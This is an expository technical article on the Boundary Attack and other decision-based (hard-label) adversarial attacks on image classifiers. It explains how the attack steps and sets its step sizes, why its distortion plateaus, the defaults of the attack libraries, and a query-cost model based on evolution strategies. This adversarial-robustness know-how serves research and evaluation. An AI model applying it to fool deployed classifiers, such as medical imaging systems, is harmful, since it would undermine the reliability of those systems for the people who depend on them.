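# Why decision-based attacks such as the Boundary Attack stop reducing distortion, and how the limit depends on the target model

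## What does a decision-based attack see, and what does it try to minimise?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns the name of a class, such as "tiger cat" or "bus". A decision-based attack, sometimes called a hard-label attack, tries to fool a classifier by submitting pictures and observing only the class names it returns. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) presents the Boundary Attack, which it describes as the first effective attack of this kind on deep networks and natural photographs. The attack starts from a heavily altered picture that the network already labels wrongly and moves it towards the original, keeping only the moves that leave the label wrong. The alteration shrinks fast at first, then slowly, and eventually stops shrinking at a level that depends on the picture and the network. It can stop shrinking for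 several reasons, only one of which is a true limit of the network.

### Scores, labels and adversarial examples

Brendel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a tiger cat. The photograph is 224 by 224 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image is a list of 150,528 numbers. That count is the input dimension, N. Dividing each number by its maximum value puts them all between 0 and 1.

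The network uses these numbers to compute a raw score, or logit, for each class. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, usually have 1,000 classes and so 1,000 logits. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The label is the class with the highest score, so it leaves out most of what the network computed. For example, a network that gives "tiger cat" a probability of 0.99 returns the same label as one that gives it 0.40 and the nearest rival 0.39.

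An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that the classifier's output changes. VGG-19, an image network from 2014, might correctly classify a photo of a tiger cat but label it "bus" after a small, well-chosen change to the pixels, even though people still see a cat. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists designing models that resist such changes without losing accuracy as an open problem.

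### What the attacker can observe

Attackers differ in how much of the network's computation they can observe. A gradient-based attacker has the whole network and can calculate in one backward pass how strongly a small change to each of the 150,528 values would raise or lower the score for "tiger cat". A score-based attacker sees only the probabilities, but can estimate these effects by changing the picture slightly and noting, for example, that the probability of "tiger cat" fell from 0.93 to 0.92. A transfer-based attacker trains a substitute network on similar data, uses its gradients to alter the picture, and relies on the observation that such pictures often fool other networks too.

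A decision-based attacker sees only the label the model returns. If a small change to a picture lowers the probability of "tiger cat" from 0.93 to 0.92, the label is still "tiger cat", and the attacker learns almost nothing about which direction to move in. Submitting one picture and getting back its label is called a query, and because each query reveals so little, the attack needs many of them. Brendel and colleagues counted the passes that three attacks made through ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, averaged over 20 pictures. DeepFool, a gradient-based method, needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes. The Carlini and Wagner attack, also gradient-based, needed 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million forward passes and no backward passes.

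Decision-based attacks matter in practice because an outsider often sees only a model's label. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, point out that medical imaging systems and commercial interfaces often withhold confidence values deliberately, to protect privacy or because mobile devices have limited capacity. These attacks are also useful in research because they don't use gradients, so they still work against defences that make gradients useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary further from the original image.

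### The optimisation problem

Write x for the original picture, f for the classifier and x′ for an altered picture. The adversarial side, A, is the set of all inputs that meet the attacker's goal. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, give the two usual versions:

- untargeted: A contains every x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x), so any label except "tiger cat" will do;
- targeted: A contains every x′ with f(x′) = t, where t is one class chosen in advance, such as "dalmatian".

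The decision boundary is the surface that separates A from all other inputs. The attacker's problem is then

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ over all valid pictures x′ in A,

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two pictures and a valid picture has all its values between 0 and 1. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, a later decision-based method, state the same problem and also show what the label conceals. Behind it stands a continuous quantity S. In the untargeted case S is the highest score among the rival classes minus the score of the original class. It is positive on the adversarial side, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. The attacker learns the sign of S and never its size.

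The attacker has both the original image and the candidate, so it can compute the distance between them exactly without querying the model. It uses all its queries to test the constraint that the candidate must be adversarial.

The problem also explains why every decision-based attack needs a starting point that already meets the goal. Every input in a region around the original gets the label "tiger cat", so an attacker who samples only inside that region always receives the same answer and can't learn where the region ends. If the attacker also has an input that meets the goal, the label must change somewhere on the straight line between that input and the original. The attacker can find such a place by repeatedly querying the midpoint and keeping the half that has one end that meets the goal and one that doesn't. Ten queries narrow the location to about a thousandth of the line. The line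 may cross the boundary more than once, and halving finds one of the crossings, which need not be the nearest. Because an attack needs this starting point, Brendel and colleagues include in their threat model that the attacker knows at least one successful alteration, however large.

A starting image for an untargeted attack is easy to find. Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel value at random and discard the result if the network returns the original label. The network will rarely classify random noise as a dalmatian, so an attack targeting that class starts from a real photograph of a dalmatian. That photograph is correctly labelled and counts as adversarial only in the sense that it satisfies the attacker's criterion.

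Yuan and colleagues measured how hard it can be to start a targeted attack that searches over directions instead of pictures. Each direction specifies only whether each pixel value goes up or down, and all the values change by the same amount. On ImageNet with the DenseNet-121 network, directions derived from an unrelated picture reached the target class in 0.5 per cent of cases, and those derived from a picture of the target class did so in 10 per cent. The Boundary Attack avoids this difficulty because it starts from the whole target picture.

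Liu and colleagues describe the attack as a search for the direction v that minimises g(v), the distance from x to the boundary along v. Here v is a vector of length one, and g(v) is infinite if the line in that direction never reaches the adversarial side. The smallest value of g over all directions is the smallest distance that any attack could achieve.

### How to measure distortion

Distortion, r, is the distance between the current altered picture and the original. Most papers use either the L2 or the L∞ distance. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in the N values. The L∞ distance is the largest difference in any single value.

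L2 and L∞ can rank the same two alterations in opposite order. If an attacker shifts every value in the tiger cat picture by 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, the L∞ distortion is 8/255, or about 0.03, and the L2 distortion is √150,528 times as large, or about 12.2. If the attacker instead changes a single value from 0 to 1, both distortions are 1. The first alteration is therefore about twelve times as large as the second under L2, but only about one-thirtieth as large under L∞. This means that a distortion level reached under one measure cannot be compared directly with a level reached under the other. The Boundary Attack reduces L2 distortion, so r means L2 distortion unless otherwise stated.

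The original results on the Boundary Attack come in a third form, the mean squared error per value, s, which is the sum of the squared differences divided by N. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, the software library that contains the reference implementation of the attack, divide all values by their allowed range before they compute it, so s refers to the scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying by N and taking the root recovers the L2 distance:

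r = √(N · s).

Brendel and colleagues report a median s of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ for ResNet-50 over 250 pictures in the untargeted setting. With N = 150,528, this gives a median r of √0.01505, or about 0.12. Converting this way works for a median, though not for a mean, because the square root preserves order. The typical change in a single value is √s, or about 0.0003, which is less than a tenth of one level on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

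Published figures are easy to misread without converting between s and distance. Chen and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack against a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet with 20,000 queries per picture and report a median L2 distance of 2.71, or about 1.8 brightness levels per value. That is 22 times the distance Brendel and colleagues reached, but the equivalent s, 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, is almost 500 times theirs. The ratio is rough because the two teams used different pictures, but most of the gap is presumably because Brendel and colleagues used more than a million queries.

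Recent work often reports a success rate instead of a distance. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, set a maximum L∞ distortion and a query budget (the number of queries allowed), then measure the share of pictures for which the attack gets below that maximum within the budget. This rate doesn't show the distortion at which each run would have stopped improving.

### The minimum distance and the floor

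The minimum adversarial distance, d, is the distance from the original image to the nearest adversarial input. It depends on the image, the network, the distance measure and the attack's goal. When the other three are fixed, the network determines d, mainly through how far the original class's score exceeds those of its rivals and how fast that lead changes as the input changes.

Whether the attack is targeted also affects d. Any image classified as "dalmatian" is also classified as "not tiger cat", so the targeted adversarial side is part of the untargeted one, and the targeted d is always at least as large as the untargeted d. The results of Brendel and colleagues are consistent with this. On VGG-19, the Boundary Attack reached a median distortion of about 0.21 without a target and 1.2 with a randomly chosen one, after conversion to L2.

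The distortion floor is the level at which distortion stops falling in an actual run. It can equal d or be higher, but it cannot be lower, because the run ends at an adversarial input and d is the smallest distance at which one exists. Every successful attack therefore proves that d ≤ r.

It gives no lower bound on d, because that would require ruling out every misclassified input within some radius, and queries only test single points. No matter how many queries return "tiger cat", a small region classified as "bus" may lie between the tested points, unless we can assume a limit on how quickly the network's scores change. Rauber and colleagues call finding the true minimum "close to impossible in any practical setting". They recommend running as many different attacks as possible and taking the smallest distortion that any of them finds, which is still an upper bound, though a tighter one.

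Brendel and colleagues' table shows why a second attack is useful. On ResNet-50, DeepFool reached a median s of 7.5 × 10⁻⁸, against 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ for the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack's median could not be higher if it had done at least as well as DeepFool on every picture, so for some pictures its final distortion was above d, even after the usual million or so queries.

On very small networks, d can be calculated. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained a network with fewer than 100 hidden units to read handwritten digits. They then applied Reluplex, a program that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or produces one. Starting from the results of Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack, they repeatedly halved the range of possible distances to approach the true minimum. Under the L∞ measure,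 the search finished in 38 of 90 cases. In those cases the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038, but in many instances across their experiments the true minimum was 30 or 40 per cent below the attack's best result. Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap to local minima, points that no small move can improve on although a better solution exists elsewhere. An attack that sees only labels is no better protected against local minima than this one, which had full access to the gradients.

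Exact calculation is too slow for larger networks, so researchers use methods that prove a lower bound on d by simplifying the network. These bounds can be loose. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared such lower bounds with the upper bounds from a gradient-based attack on ten handwritten digits. For both ordinarily trained networks and those trained on adversarial examples, the proven bound was between 1.5 and 5 times smaller than the distortion the attack found, and the true d lay somewhere between the two.

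### Why a run may go flat

When the distortion in a run of the Boundary Attack stops falling, the simplest explanation is that it has reached d, and no attack could go lower. The run may instead have settled in a local minimum, a boundary point closer to the original than all the boundary points around it, while a nearer one exists elsewhere. The step size may also have collapsed, since the attack adjusts the length of its own moves and can make them too short for visible progress even when better points are within reach. Or the query budget may have run out while the distortion was still falling slowly, in which case the last value is not a limit. Finally, the system may round its inputs, which can erase a small change before it reaches the network, or add randomness to its answers, which can make the label for a small change unreliable.

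## How does the Boundary Attack take a step, and when does it stop?

The Boundary Attack repeats a routine in which two parameters, δ and ε, set the length of each move, and the attack adjusts both as it runs. It stops when ε is close to zero or when it reaches the attacker's step limit. Neither condition means that the distortion has reached d, the minimum adversarial distance.

### One step in order

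A run starts from random noise or, in a targeted attack, from a photograph of the target class. The goal can be almost anything the attacker can check from the model's output. For example, Brendel and colleagues mention requiring the original class to drop out of the model's top few guesses.

Each step of the Boundary Attack starts from the current picture x′, at distance r from the original x. Ideally, the attack would draw a move at random from all moves of length δr that produce a valid picture and shorten the distance to the original by εr. Sampling from exactly that set is difficult, so the attack approximates it in stages.

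1. It draws N random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, one for each pixel value. Together they form an arrow in a random direction.
2. It rescales the arrow to length δr.
3. It shifts the arrow's end point onto the sphere of radius r around the original. This completes the orthogonal step, a sideways move that leaves the distortion unchanged.
4. It moves from there straight towards the original by εr. This is the source step, and it brings the distance down to (1 − ε)r.
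5. It clips the result, setting any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. Brendel and colleagues enforce this range at the earlier stages too.
6. It queries the model and accepts the new point if the label meets the goal. Otherwise it stays at x′ and draws again.

Fu, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks*, give the same move as an explicit program. Their system, AutoDA, searches for new attacks by combining ten basic mathematical operations, and they express the Boundary Attack in those operations for comparison. Leaving out the clipping, their program amounts to two formulas:

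y = x + (x′ − x + δr·t) / √(1 + δ²)

c = y + ε(x − y)

Here t is the random arrow after the program has removed any part pointing towards or away from the original and scaled the rest to length one, y is the end of the orthogonal step, and c is the final candidate. Dividing by √(1 + δ²) brings the distance from the original back to r, because a straight sideways move lengthens it to r√(1 + δ²) by Pythagoras' theorem.

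The program removes the part of the random step that points toward or away from the original image before rescaling, whereas Brendel and colleagues rescale first. The order hardly matters for a photograph. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, the part of a random vector that lies along any given line is typically about 1/388 of the vector's length, so nearly all of the step is already perpendicular to the direction of the original image.

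### An accepted and a rejected step

A grey picture with only two pixels can be treated as a point with two coordinates. Suppose the original is (0.2, 0.2), which the classifier labels "tiger cat", and the classifier returns "bus" whenever the second value is 0.59 or more. The nearest adversarial input is then (0.2, 0.59), and d is 0.39.

The attack is currently at (0.5, 0.6), which the classifier labels "bus". This point differs from the original by 0.3 and 0.4, so r is 0.5. In this example δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.05, both larger than usual to make the moves visible. In two dimensions, a sideways move can go in only two directions, here up and to the left or down and to the right.

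Suppose the draw points up and to the left. The sideways move has length 0.05 and leads to (0.46, 0.63), which is 0.5025 from the original. The attack then pulls this point back onto the circle of radius 0.5, at (0.459, 0.628). The classifier labels this point "bus", so the attack takes the source step, moving 5 per cent of the way to the original, to (0.446, 0.606). The label is still "bus", so the attack accepts the point and r falls to 0.475.

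Now suppose the next draw points down and to the right. The sideways move ends at (0.485, 0.580), where the second value is below 0.59 and the classifier returns "tiger cat". The attack rejects the point and stays at (0.446, 0.606), so r is still 0.475.

The attack moves sideways because a source step alone can fail. A source step of 5 per cent taken directly from the first position, (0.5, 0.6), would have landed on the rejected point, (0.485, 0.580). The first step succeeded because the sideways move had carried the picture deeper into the "bus" region, leaving room to move inwards.

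A longer source step can use up that room. With ε at 0.10, the first draw would have led to (0.433, 0.585), which the classifier labels "tiger cat". The attack would have discarded the whole candidate, including the sideways move that had passed its own test.

### What the acceptance rule implies

The recorded distortion can never rise. Each candidate lies at distance (1 − ε)r or less, because clipping towards a range that contains the original cannot move a point further from it. Fu and colleagues also check directly that each new point is closer than the last before they accept it. Ignoring the small effect of clipping, the distortion after k accepted steps is

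r_k = r_0 × (1 − ε_1) × (1 − ε_2) × … × (1 − ε_k),

where r_0 is the starting distance and ε_i is the size of the source step at the i-th acceptance. Rejected steps do not appear in the formula. A flat stretch in a plot of distortion against queries therefore means that the attack is rejecting nearly everything, or that it is accepting steps too short to show.

A picture of uniform random noise typically lies at an L2 distance of at least 112 from a photograph of 150,528 values. By the formula, about 680 accepted steps with ε = 0.01 would reduce that distance to 0.12, the median that the Boundary Attack reached on ResNet-50. The actual runs took 1.2 million forward passes on average. Almost all of those passes must have gone to rejected candidates or to source steps far shorter than 1 per cent, because of the geometry near the boundary.

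A rejected query affects only the success rates that the attack uses to set its step sizes. The image stays the same, and the rejection does not influence the direction of the next draw. Brendel and colleagues suggest that the method could be improved by letting recent successes and failures shape later draws.

The rule can also keep the attack from reaching a closer adversarial input. Suppose the two-pixel classifier also returned "bus" whenever the second value was 0.05 or less. The nearest adversarial input would then be (0.2, 0.05), only 0.15 from the original. To reach it, a run at (0.446, 0.606) would have to get past a band of "tiger cat" pictures 0.54 wide, and the attack rejects every point in that band.

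The attack can jump over a much narrower band because it queries only the points where it lands, not the path between them. But with δ and ε at 0.01 and r at 0.475, a jump covers less than 0.007. The attack also can't move away from the original to get around an obstacle, because it would have to accept a larger distortion for a while.

### How the attack sets δ and ε

The attack sets both δ and ε as fractions of the current distance r, because the distortion falls by a factor of several hundred over a run and fixed step lengths would work badly. It also adjusts these fractions as it runs. Brendel and colleagues took this idea from trust-region methods, which lengthen or shorten their steps according to how accurate a simple local approximation of the problem has been so far.

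Close to a flat boundary, a random orthogonal step is about as likely to stay on the adversarial side as to leave it, so about half of these steps should pass. If far fewer pass, the boundary is probably bending within the length of a step, and the attack reduces δ. If about half or more pass, it increases δ.

In the two-pixel example, starting from (0.5, 0.6) with δ at 0.1, one of the two possible sideways moves passes and the other fails. With δ at 0.01, both pass, because the starting point is slightly above the boundary and a move that short cannot reach it. The rule would then lengthen the step.

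To apply the rule, the attack has to query the point y before it tries the source step. A step therefore takes one query if the orthogonal move fails and two if it passes.

The attack reduces ε when too few source steps succeed and increases it when too many do. Brendel and colleagues give no target success rate for ε. For comparison, Fu and colleagues aim for 25 per cent in their own attacks, which have a single step size. If nearly every attempt fails for ten iterations, that step size roughly halves.

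Adjusting δ may be unnecessary. Fu and colleagues state that keeping it fixed throughout a run has a "negligible performance impact" if the starting value is suitable, which leaves only ε to adjust. They do not report an experiment that isolates this effect, so the claim is best read as practical experience with the attack. It is plausible because ε alone determines how much distortion an accepted step removes, while δ affects how often a step succeeds. A fixed δ could still do harm if it is too large for the local shape of the boundary, because nearly every orthogonal step would fail and the attack would have no rule for shortening them.

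### What convergence means

Brendel and colleagues regard a run as converged when ε goes to zero. This is correct near the point (0.2, 0.59) in the two-pixel example, where any source step longer than the small remaining gap changes the label to "tiger cat". The attack therefore keeps cutting ε while r settles at d = 0.39.

But ε would behave the same way if the classifier also returned "bus" for second values of 0.05 or less. The run would again settle near (0.2, 0.59) at a distance of 0.39, although d would now be 0.15. The criterion depends only on whether inward moves from the current position succeed, so it shows that progress has stopped but not whether the distance has reached d. The same ambiguity arises with real networks. Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on a single image and found that it converged to two different minima with similar distances.

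The step-size rule can also stop progress by itself. Suppose ε starts at 0.01 and halves after every accepted step. The source steps then add up to only 0.02, so by the product formula the distortion can never fall below about 98 per cent of its starting value. More generally, if the sum of all the ε_i is finite, r levels off above zero whatever the model's boundary looks like. A vanishing ε is therefore a reason to restart with larger steps before drawing conclusions about the model.

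### Library defaults that can end a run early

Most users run the attack from a software library, whose default settings determine when the run ends. The versions in Foolbox and in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* module start with the same step sizes but have very different limits on run length.

| Setting | Foolbox | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox |
|---|---|---|
| Starting δ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
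| Starting ε | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Factor for changing step sizes | 1.5 | 0.667, which is about 1/1.5 |
| Limit on the run | 25,000 steps | 5,000 iterations, each with up to 25 trials of 20 samples |
| Stopping test | ε below 0.0000001 | perturbation below 0 |
| Default search for a starting point | blends the original with noise until the label changes | up to 100 trials |

Neither library's documentation gives the success rates at which the step sizes change, so a user who needs them has to look in the source code.

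A run that stops early has most likely reached the limit on steps. Each step takes one or two queries, so Foolbox's limit of 25,000 steps amounts to between 25,000 and 50,000 queries. That is 2 to 4 per cent of the number the ResNet-50 runs took, so a run that reaches the limit may well still be reducing distortion.

Foolbox's stopping test can end the attack sooner. Starting from 0.01, ε falls below the threshold after 29 more reductions than increases, since 1.5 to the power of 29 is about 128,000. If ε really cannot be larger, stopping there makes little difference, because even 25,000 accepted steps of that size would remove only a quarter of one per cent of the distortion. But ε may also have fallen that far by chance or because of a difficult part of the boundary, and could have recovered if the attack had continued. The original implementation made an additional check before declaring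 convergence, but the current version does not. According to the documentation, pictures processed in the same batch can also influence each other slightly, so a picture may end at a somewhat different distortion when run alone.

With its default settings, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's Boundary Attack has no working convergence test. It is supposed to stop when the perturbation becomes smaller than a chosen minimum, but the default minimum is zero, so this never happens. When the attack reaches its iteration limit, a user therefore can't tell from that alone whether progress had ended.

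"Iteration" also means something different here. With 20 samples per trial, 5,000 iterations use at least 100,000 queries, and can use more than two million if most iterations need all 25 trials. Running this version and Foolbox's for the same number of iterations would therefore give them very different query budgets.

The toolbox also runs a targeted attack by default, and it allows 100 trials to generate a starting point. Random noise rarely works as a starting point for a targeted attack, so the run may not start properly unless the user supplies an image of the target class.

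Defaults also change between versions. An older release, documented in Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, allowed 5,000 iterations with up to 25 directions each. A paper that reports "the Boundary Attack with default settings" therefore leaves its query budget unclear unless it names the library and version.

The lowest limit is in ARES, a library for comparing attacks and defences, where the Boundary Attack stops after 20 iterations by default. With source steps of 1 per cent, 20 accepted steps would remove at most 18 per cent of the starting distortion. Fu and colleagues adapted their Boundary Attack from the ARES code but ran their comparisons for up to 20,000 queries.

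## Why does each query gain less as the input nears the original?

Geometry explains much of why the Boundary Attack needed over a million queries on ResNet-50 when a few hundred accepted steps of 1 per cent would have been enough. Even if the decision boundary is perfectly flat and the attack always uses the best step size, the gain per query falls towards zero as the distortion r approaches the minimum adversarial distance d. The derivation below, made for this text, is idealised because it assumes a flat boundary and ignores several sources of extra queries in a real run.

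### The angle at the boundary

Suppose the boundary is a flat surface at distance d from the original, with the whole adversarial side beyond it. The current picture lies on the boundary at distance r. Two directions matter at this point: straight away from the original, and straight across the boundary into the adversarial side, which is called the boundary's normal. The angle between them is θ. The original, the current picture and the nearest adversarial input form a right-angled triangle, so

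cos θ = d/r.

In the two-pixel example, the original is (0.2, 0.2) and the boundary lies where the second value is 0.59. The line from the original to the boundary point (0.5, 0.59) runs 0.3 across and 0.39 up, so tan θ is 0.3/0.39, or about 0.77, and θ is about 38°. At the nearest boundary point, (0.2, 0.59), θ is zero. Far from the original, where r is many times d, θ is close to 90° and the line runs almost parallel to the boundary.

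Brendel and colleagues note that the longest usable source step depends on the angle of the boundary, and that as the attack nears the original, the boundary typically becomes flatter and ε has to become smaller. In the flat model, ε also has to become smaller, even though the boundary's shape doesn't change, because θ shrinks as r falls.

### How often a sideways step succeeds

Here, a point's height means its distance from the original, measured along the normal. The boundary is at height d, and a point is adversarial if its height is at least d.

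The orthogonal step moves the picture by δr in a random direction t, perpendicular to the line from the original. This changes the picture's height by δr times the component of t along the normal. Only the part of the normal perpendicular to that line contributes to this component, and that part has length sin θ. In N dimensions, a random unit vector has a component of about Z/√N along any fixed direction, where Z is drawn from the standard normal distribution. The step therefore changes the height by about δr · sin θ · Z/√N.

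The attack then pulls the point back onto the sphere of radius r by dividing by √(1 + δ²). For small δ this lowers the height by about dδ²/2. The point stays adversarial if the gain exceeds this loss:

δr · sin θ · Z/√N > dδ²/2.

Dividing both sides by δd, and using r · sin θ/d = tan θ, turns the condition into Z > δ√N/(2 tan θ). The probability of success is therefore about

P = Φ(−δ√N / (2 tan θ)),

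where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z.

For a photograph with N = 150,528 and a step of δ = 0.001, the formula gives a success rate of about 42 per cent when tan θ is 1 (θ = 45°), but about 3 per cent when tan θ is 0.1. To keep the success rate constant, δ must shrink in proportion to tan θ.

Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should succeed if they are very short. Longer steps fail more often even there, because the sphere around the original curves away from the boundary. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that the boundary is curved.

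### How much a success is worth

After a successful sideways step, the picture lies slightly above the boundary and can move straight towards the original until it reaches the boundary again. The model lets it do so exactly and at no cost in queries. The fraction by which r falls is then about the spare height divided by d:

δ · tan θ · Z/√N − δ²/2.

It helps to write the step size as δ = a · tan θ/√N, so that a measures the step relative to what the angle allows. The gain becomes

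(tan²θ/N) · (aZ − a²/2).

Averaging over all draws, and counting failures as zero, gives an expected relative gain per query of

(tan²θ/N) · [a · φ(a/2) − (a²/2) · Φ(−a/2)],

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. A very small a makes success likely but almost worthless, and a large a makes it rare. The bracket is largest at a = 1.224, where it equals about 0.202 and 27 per cent of the sideways steps succeed.

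Halving tan θ cuts the gain per query to a quarter because two effects each halve it. A sideways move of a given length gains half as much height. The attack also has to make moves half as long, because the loss from pulling the point back onto the sphere would otherwise cancel the gain.

### The link to the (1+1) evolution strategy

The constant 0.202 is well known from the (1+1) evolution strategy, a simple method for minimising a function without its gradient. Glasmachers (2017) describes the method in *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy*. It adds Gaussian noise to one point, the parent, to produce one offspring, then keeps the better of the two and repeats. It lengthens its steps after successes and shortens them after failures, usually so that about one offspring in five succeeds. Glasmachers notes that methods without such an adjustment can be as slow as pure random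 search.

Theorists usually study this strategy on the sphere function, where the value of a point is its squared distance from a single target. The Boundary Attack faces nearly the same problem when the boundary is flat. If a boundary point is a distance ρ along the surface from the nearest adversarial input, then r² = d² + ρ², so reducing r means reducing ρ. Like the strategy, the attack also uses one current point and one random candidate at a time.

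*Evolution Strategies under the 1/5 Success Rule* (Agapie, 2022) gives the same two formulas for the strategy's success probability and expected progress in high dimensions, with the same maximum at a = 1.224. *Drift Theory in Continuous Search Spaces* (2018) also gives Φ(−a/2) as the limiting success probability. *The Quantum Sphere* (Shir, 2026) uses the constants as reference values for an optimisation problem in laser pulse shaping.

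The usual target of one success in five is a compromise. According to *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013), the best success rate is about 27 per cent on the sphere function but 1/(2e), or about 18 per cent, on a corridor-shaped test function. Aiming for 20 per cent slows progress only slightly on the sphere, where Shir gives a progress constant of 0.188 instead of 0.202.

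Aiming too close to 50 per cent slows the attack more. By the formula above, the constant is 0.144 at a success rate of 40 per cent and only 0.085 at 45 per cent. An implementation of the Boundary Attack that keeps the success rate of its sideways steps very near 50 per cent could therefore lose more than half of the attainable speed.

### The whole curve

The gain per query determines how r falls over a run. Since cos θ = d/r, sin²θ equals 1 − d²/r². When r falls by a small fraction g, sin²θ falls by 2g · cos²θ. Putting in g = 0.2025 · tan²θ/N, the constant to four places, gives a fall of 0.405 · sin²θ/N per query. The quantity sin²θ therefore shrinks by the same factor with every query, and after q queries

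sin²θ(q) = sin²θ(0) · exp(−0.405 · q/N),

r(q) = d / √(1 − sin²θ(q)).

The constant 0.405 is twice 0.2025 because it applies to a squared quantity. Shir gives the same doubling for the squared distance in the evolution strategy.

When the attack starts far away, sin²θ(0) is nearly 1. For N = 150,528, r is then about 6.1 times d after 10,000 queries, 2.1 times d after 100,000 and 1.04 times d after a million. The table shows how the best sideways step and the gain shrink as r approaches d.

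| r divided by d | θ | Best δ | Average relative gain per query | Queries from a distant start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84° | 0.031 | 1 part in 7,500 | 3,700 |
| 2 | 60° | 0.0055 | 1 part in 250,000 | 107,000 |
| 1.1 | 25° | 0.0014 | 1 part in 3.5 million | 651,000 |
| 1.01 | 8° | 0.00045 | 1 part in 37 million | 1.46 million |

Early in the run, while q is much smaller than N, r is roughly d · √(N/(0.405q)), so halving the distortion takes three times as many further queries as the run has already used. Later, the excess of r over d halves about every 1.7N queries, or every 258,000 for a photograph. A plot of r against queries then looks flat, even though the excess is still halving at that rate, because nearly all of the remaining distortion is d itself. At the 1.2 million passes used in the ResNet-50 runs, the curve is about 2 per cent above d.

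In the late phase, the distance ρ to the nearest point in the flat model halves every 3.4N queries, which agrees with known results for the evolution strategy. For a simplified version of the strategy, Agapie derives lower and upper bounds of 2.5N and 5.3N on the expected halving time, and uses an experimental estimate of 3.5N.

In the model, after a successful sideways move, the picture can take a source step inwards of about 0.75 · tan²θ/N of its distance from the original, on average. A source step of 1 per cent, the default starting value in two common libraries, is therefore typical only when r is about 45 times d. At r = 2d the average is 0.0015 per cent. It falls to 0.00001 per cent (0.0000001 as a fraction), the value at which Foolbox stops a run, when r is about 1 per cent above d. Foolbox's threshold is therefore sensible for a photograph and a flat boundary, provided that ε has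 become small because r is close to d and not because the step-size rule has cut it too early.

Starting closer to the original saves the queries that a more distant run would need to reach that point. Starting at 10d saves only 3,700 queries, but starting at 2d saves 107,000. In *Polishing Decision-based Adversarial Noise with a Customized Sampling*, Shi, Han and Tian (2020) reach a similar conclusion from a different assumption, that the chance of misclassification rises with distance from the original. They argue that, for the same number of queries, a run that starts with less distortion should on average also end with less, so they start from images made with a transfer-based attack.

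The small-step approximation fails at the very start of a run, when r is hundreds of times d and the formula for the best δ gives values too large to count as small steps. Limiting δ to 0.1 during that phase would delay the curve by only a few hundred queries.

### What d and N each control

In the formula for r(q), the minimum adversarial distance d multiplies the whole curve, and N appears only in the ratio q/N. If both runs start far from the original, a network with twice the d of another has twice the distortion at every point in the run, but it doesn't take longer to come within 10 per cent of its limit. If two networks have the same input size and flat boundaries, the ratio of their distortions would therefore equal the ratio of their minimum distances, even if both runs ended early at the same number of queries.

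The speed of a run is inversely proportional to N. A 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 values, one forty-ninth as many as the photograph, so its run is 49 times as fast. After 50,000 queries, r is within 0.1 per cent of d for the small picture but still about 2.8 times d for the photograph. A number of queries that is ample for small test pictures can therefore leave a run on full-size photographs far from its limit.

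This dependence on N extends beyond the flat model. *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-ES on Locally Strongly Convex and Lipschitz Smooth* (Morinaga, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a broad class of smooth, bowl-shaped functions, the evolution strategy cannot shrink the distance to the minimum faster than by a factor of exp(−1/N) per query over a long run. The number of queries needed to reduce the distance by a given factor must therefore grow at least in proportion to N, however well the step size suits the function.

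Drawing the random steps from a smaller space of M dimensions helps only if that space contains more of the boundary's normal than a randomly chosen one would, for example because the network is especially sensitive to smooth changes across the picture. M replaces N in the exponent, so the run settles sooner, but the attack can reach only part of the picture space, and the nearest adversarial input in that part is further away. If the smaller space is chosen at random, the minimum distance rises by a factor of about √(N/M), so with M = N/100 the limit is ten times as high. The attack gains nothing early in the run either, because the larger distance exactly cancels the faster pace there.

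The distance d may also change with image resolution. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares attacks on the same kinds of image at resolutions from 64 to 400 and concludes, based on the mean squared error per value, that adversarial examples become easier to make as resolution rises. On the Food-30 images, the average error for untargeted attacks fell from 3.15 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.66 × 10⁻⁵. If the resolutions are the side lengths of square images, the number of values rose 39-fold and the corresponding L2 distance rose by a factor of about 2.7. In L2 terms, a higher resolution therefore probably both raises the curve and makes it fall more slowly.

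### Step sizes in a real run

The model assumes that the attack always uses the best δ. How much a worse choice slows the attack depends on the length of the run. With δ fixed at 0.01 and N = 150,528, the gain per query is about a third of the best possible after 1,000 queries and about 95 per cent of it after 20,000. This may explain why Fu and colleagues, who used at most 20,000 queries, considered it harmless to keep δ fixed. Once r has fallen to 1.3d, however, only one sideways step in a hundred succeeds, and the success rate then drops very quickly, so the same setting would stop a run of a million queries well above d.

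A step of constant absolute length is worse, because it becomes larger relative to r as r falls. Shi and colleagues observe that with constant step sizes, queries gradually succeed less often as the distortion shrinks. In the flat model, the ideal sideways step at 2d succeeds 27 per cent of the time, but a step of the same length in pixel units succeeds only about once in 77,000 attempts at 1.1d.

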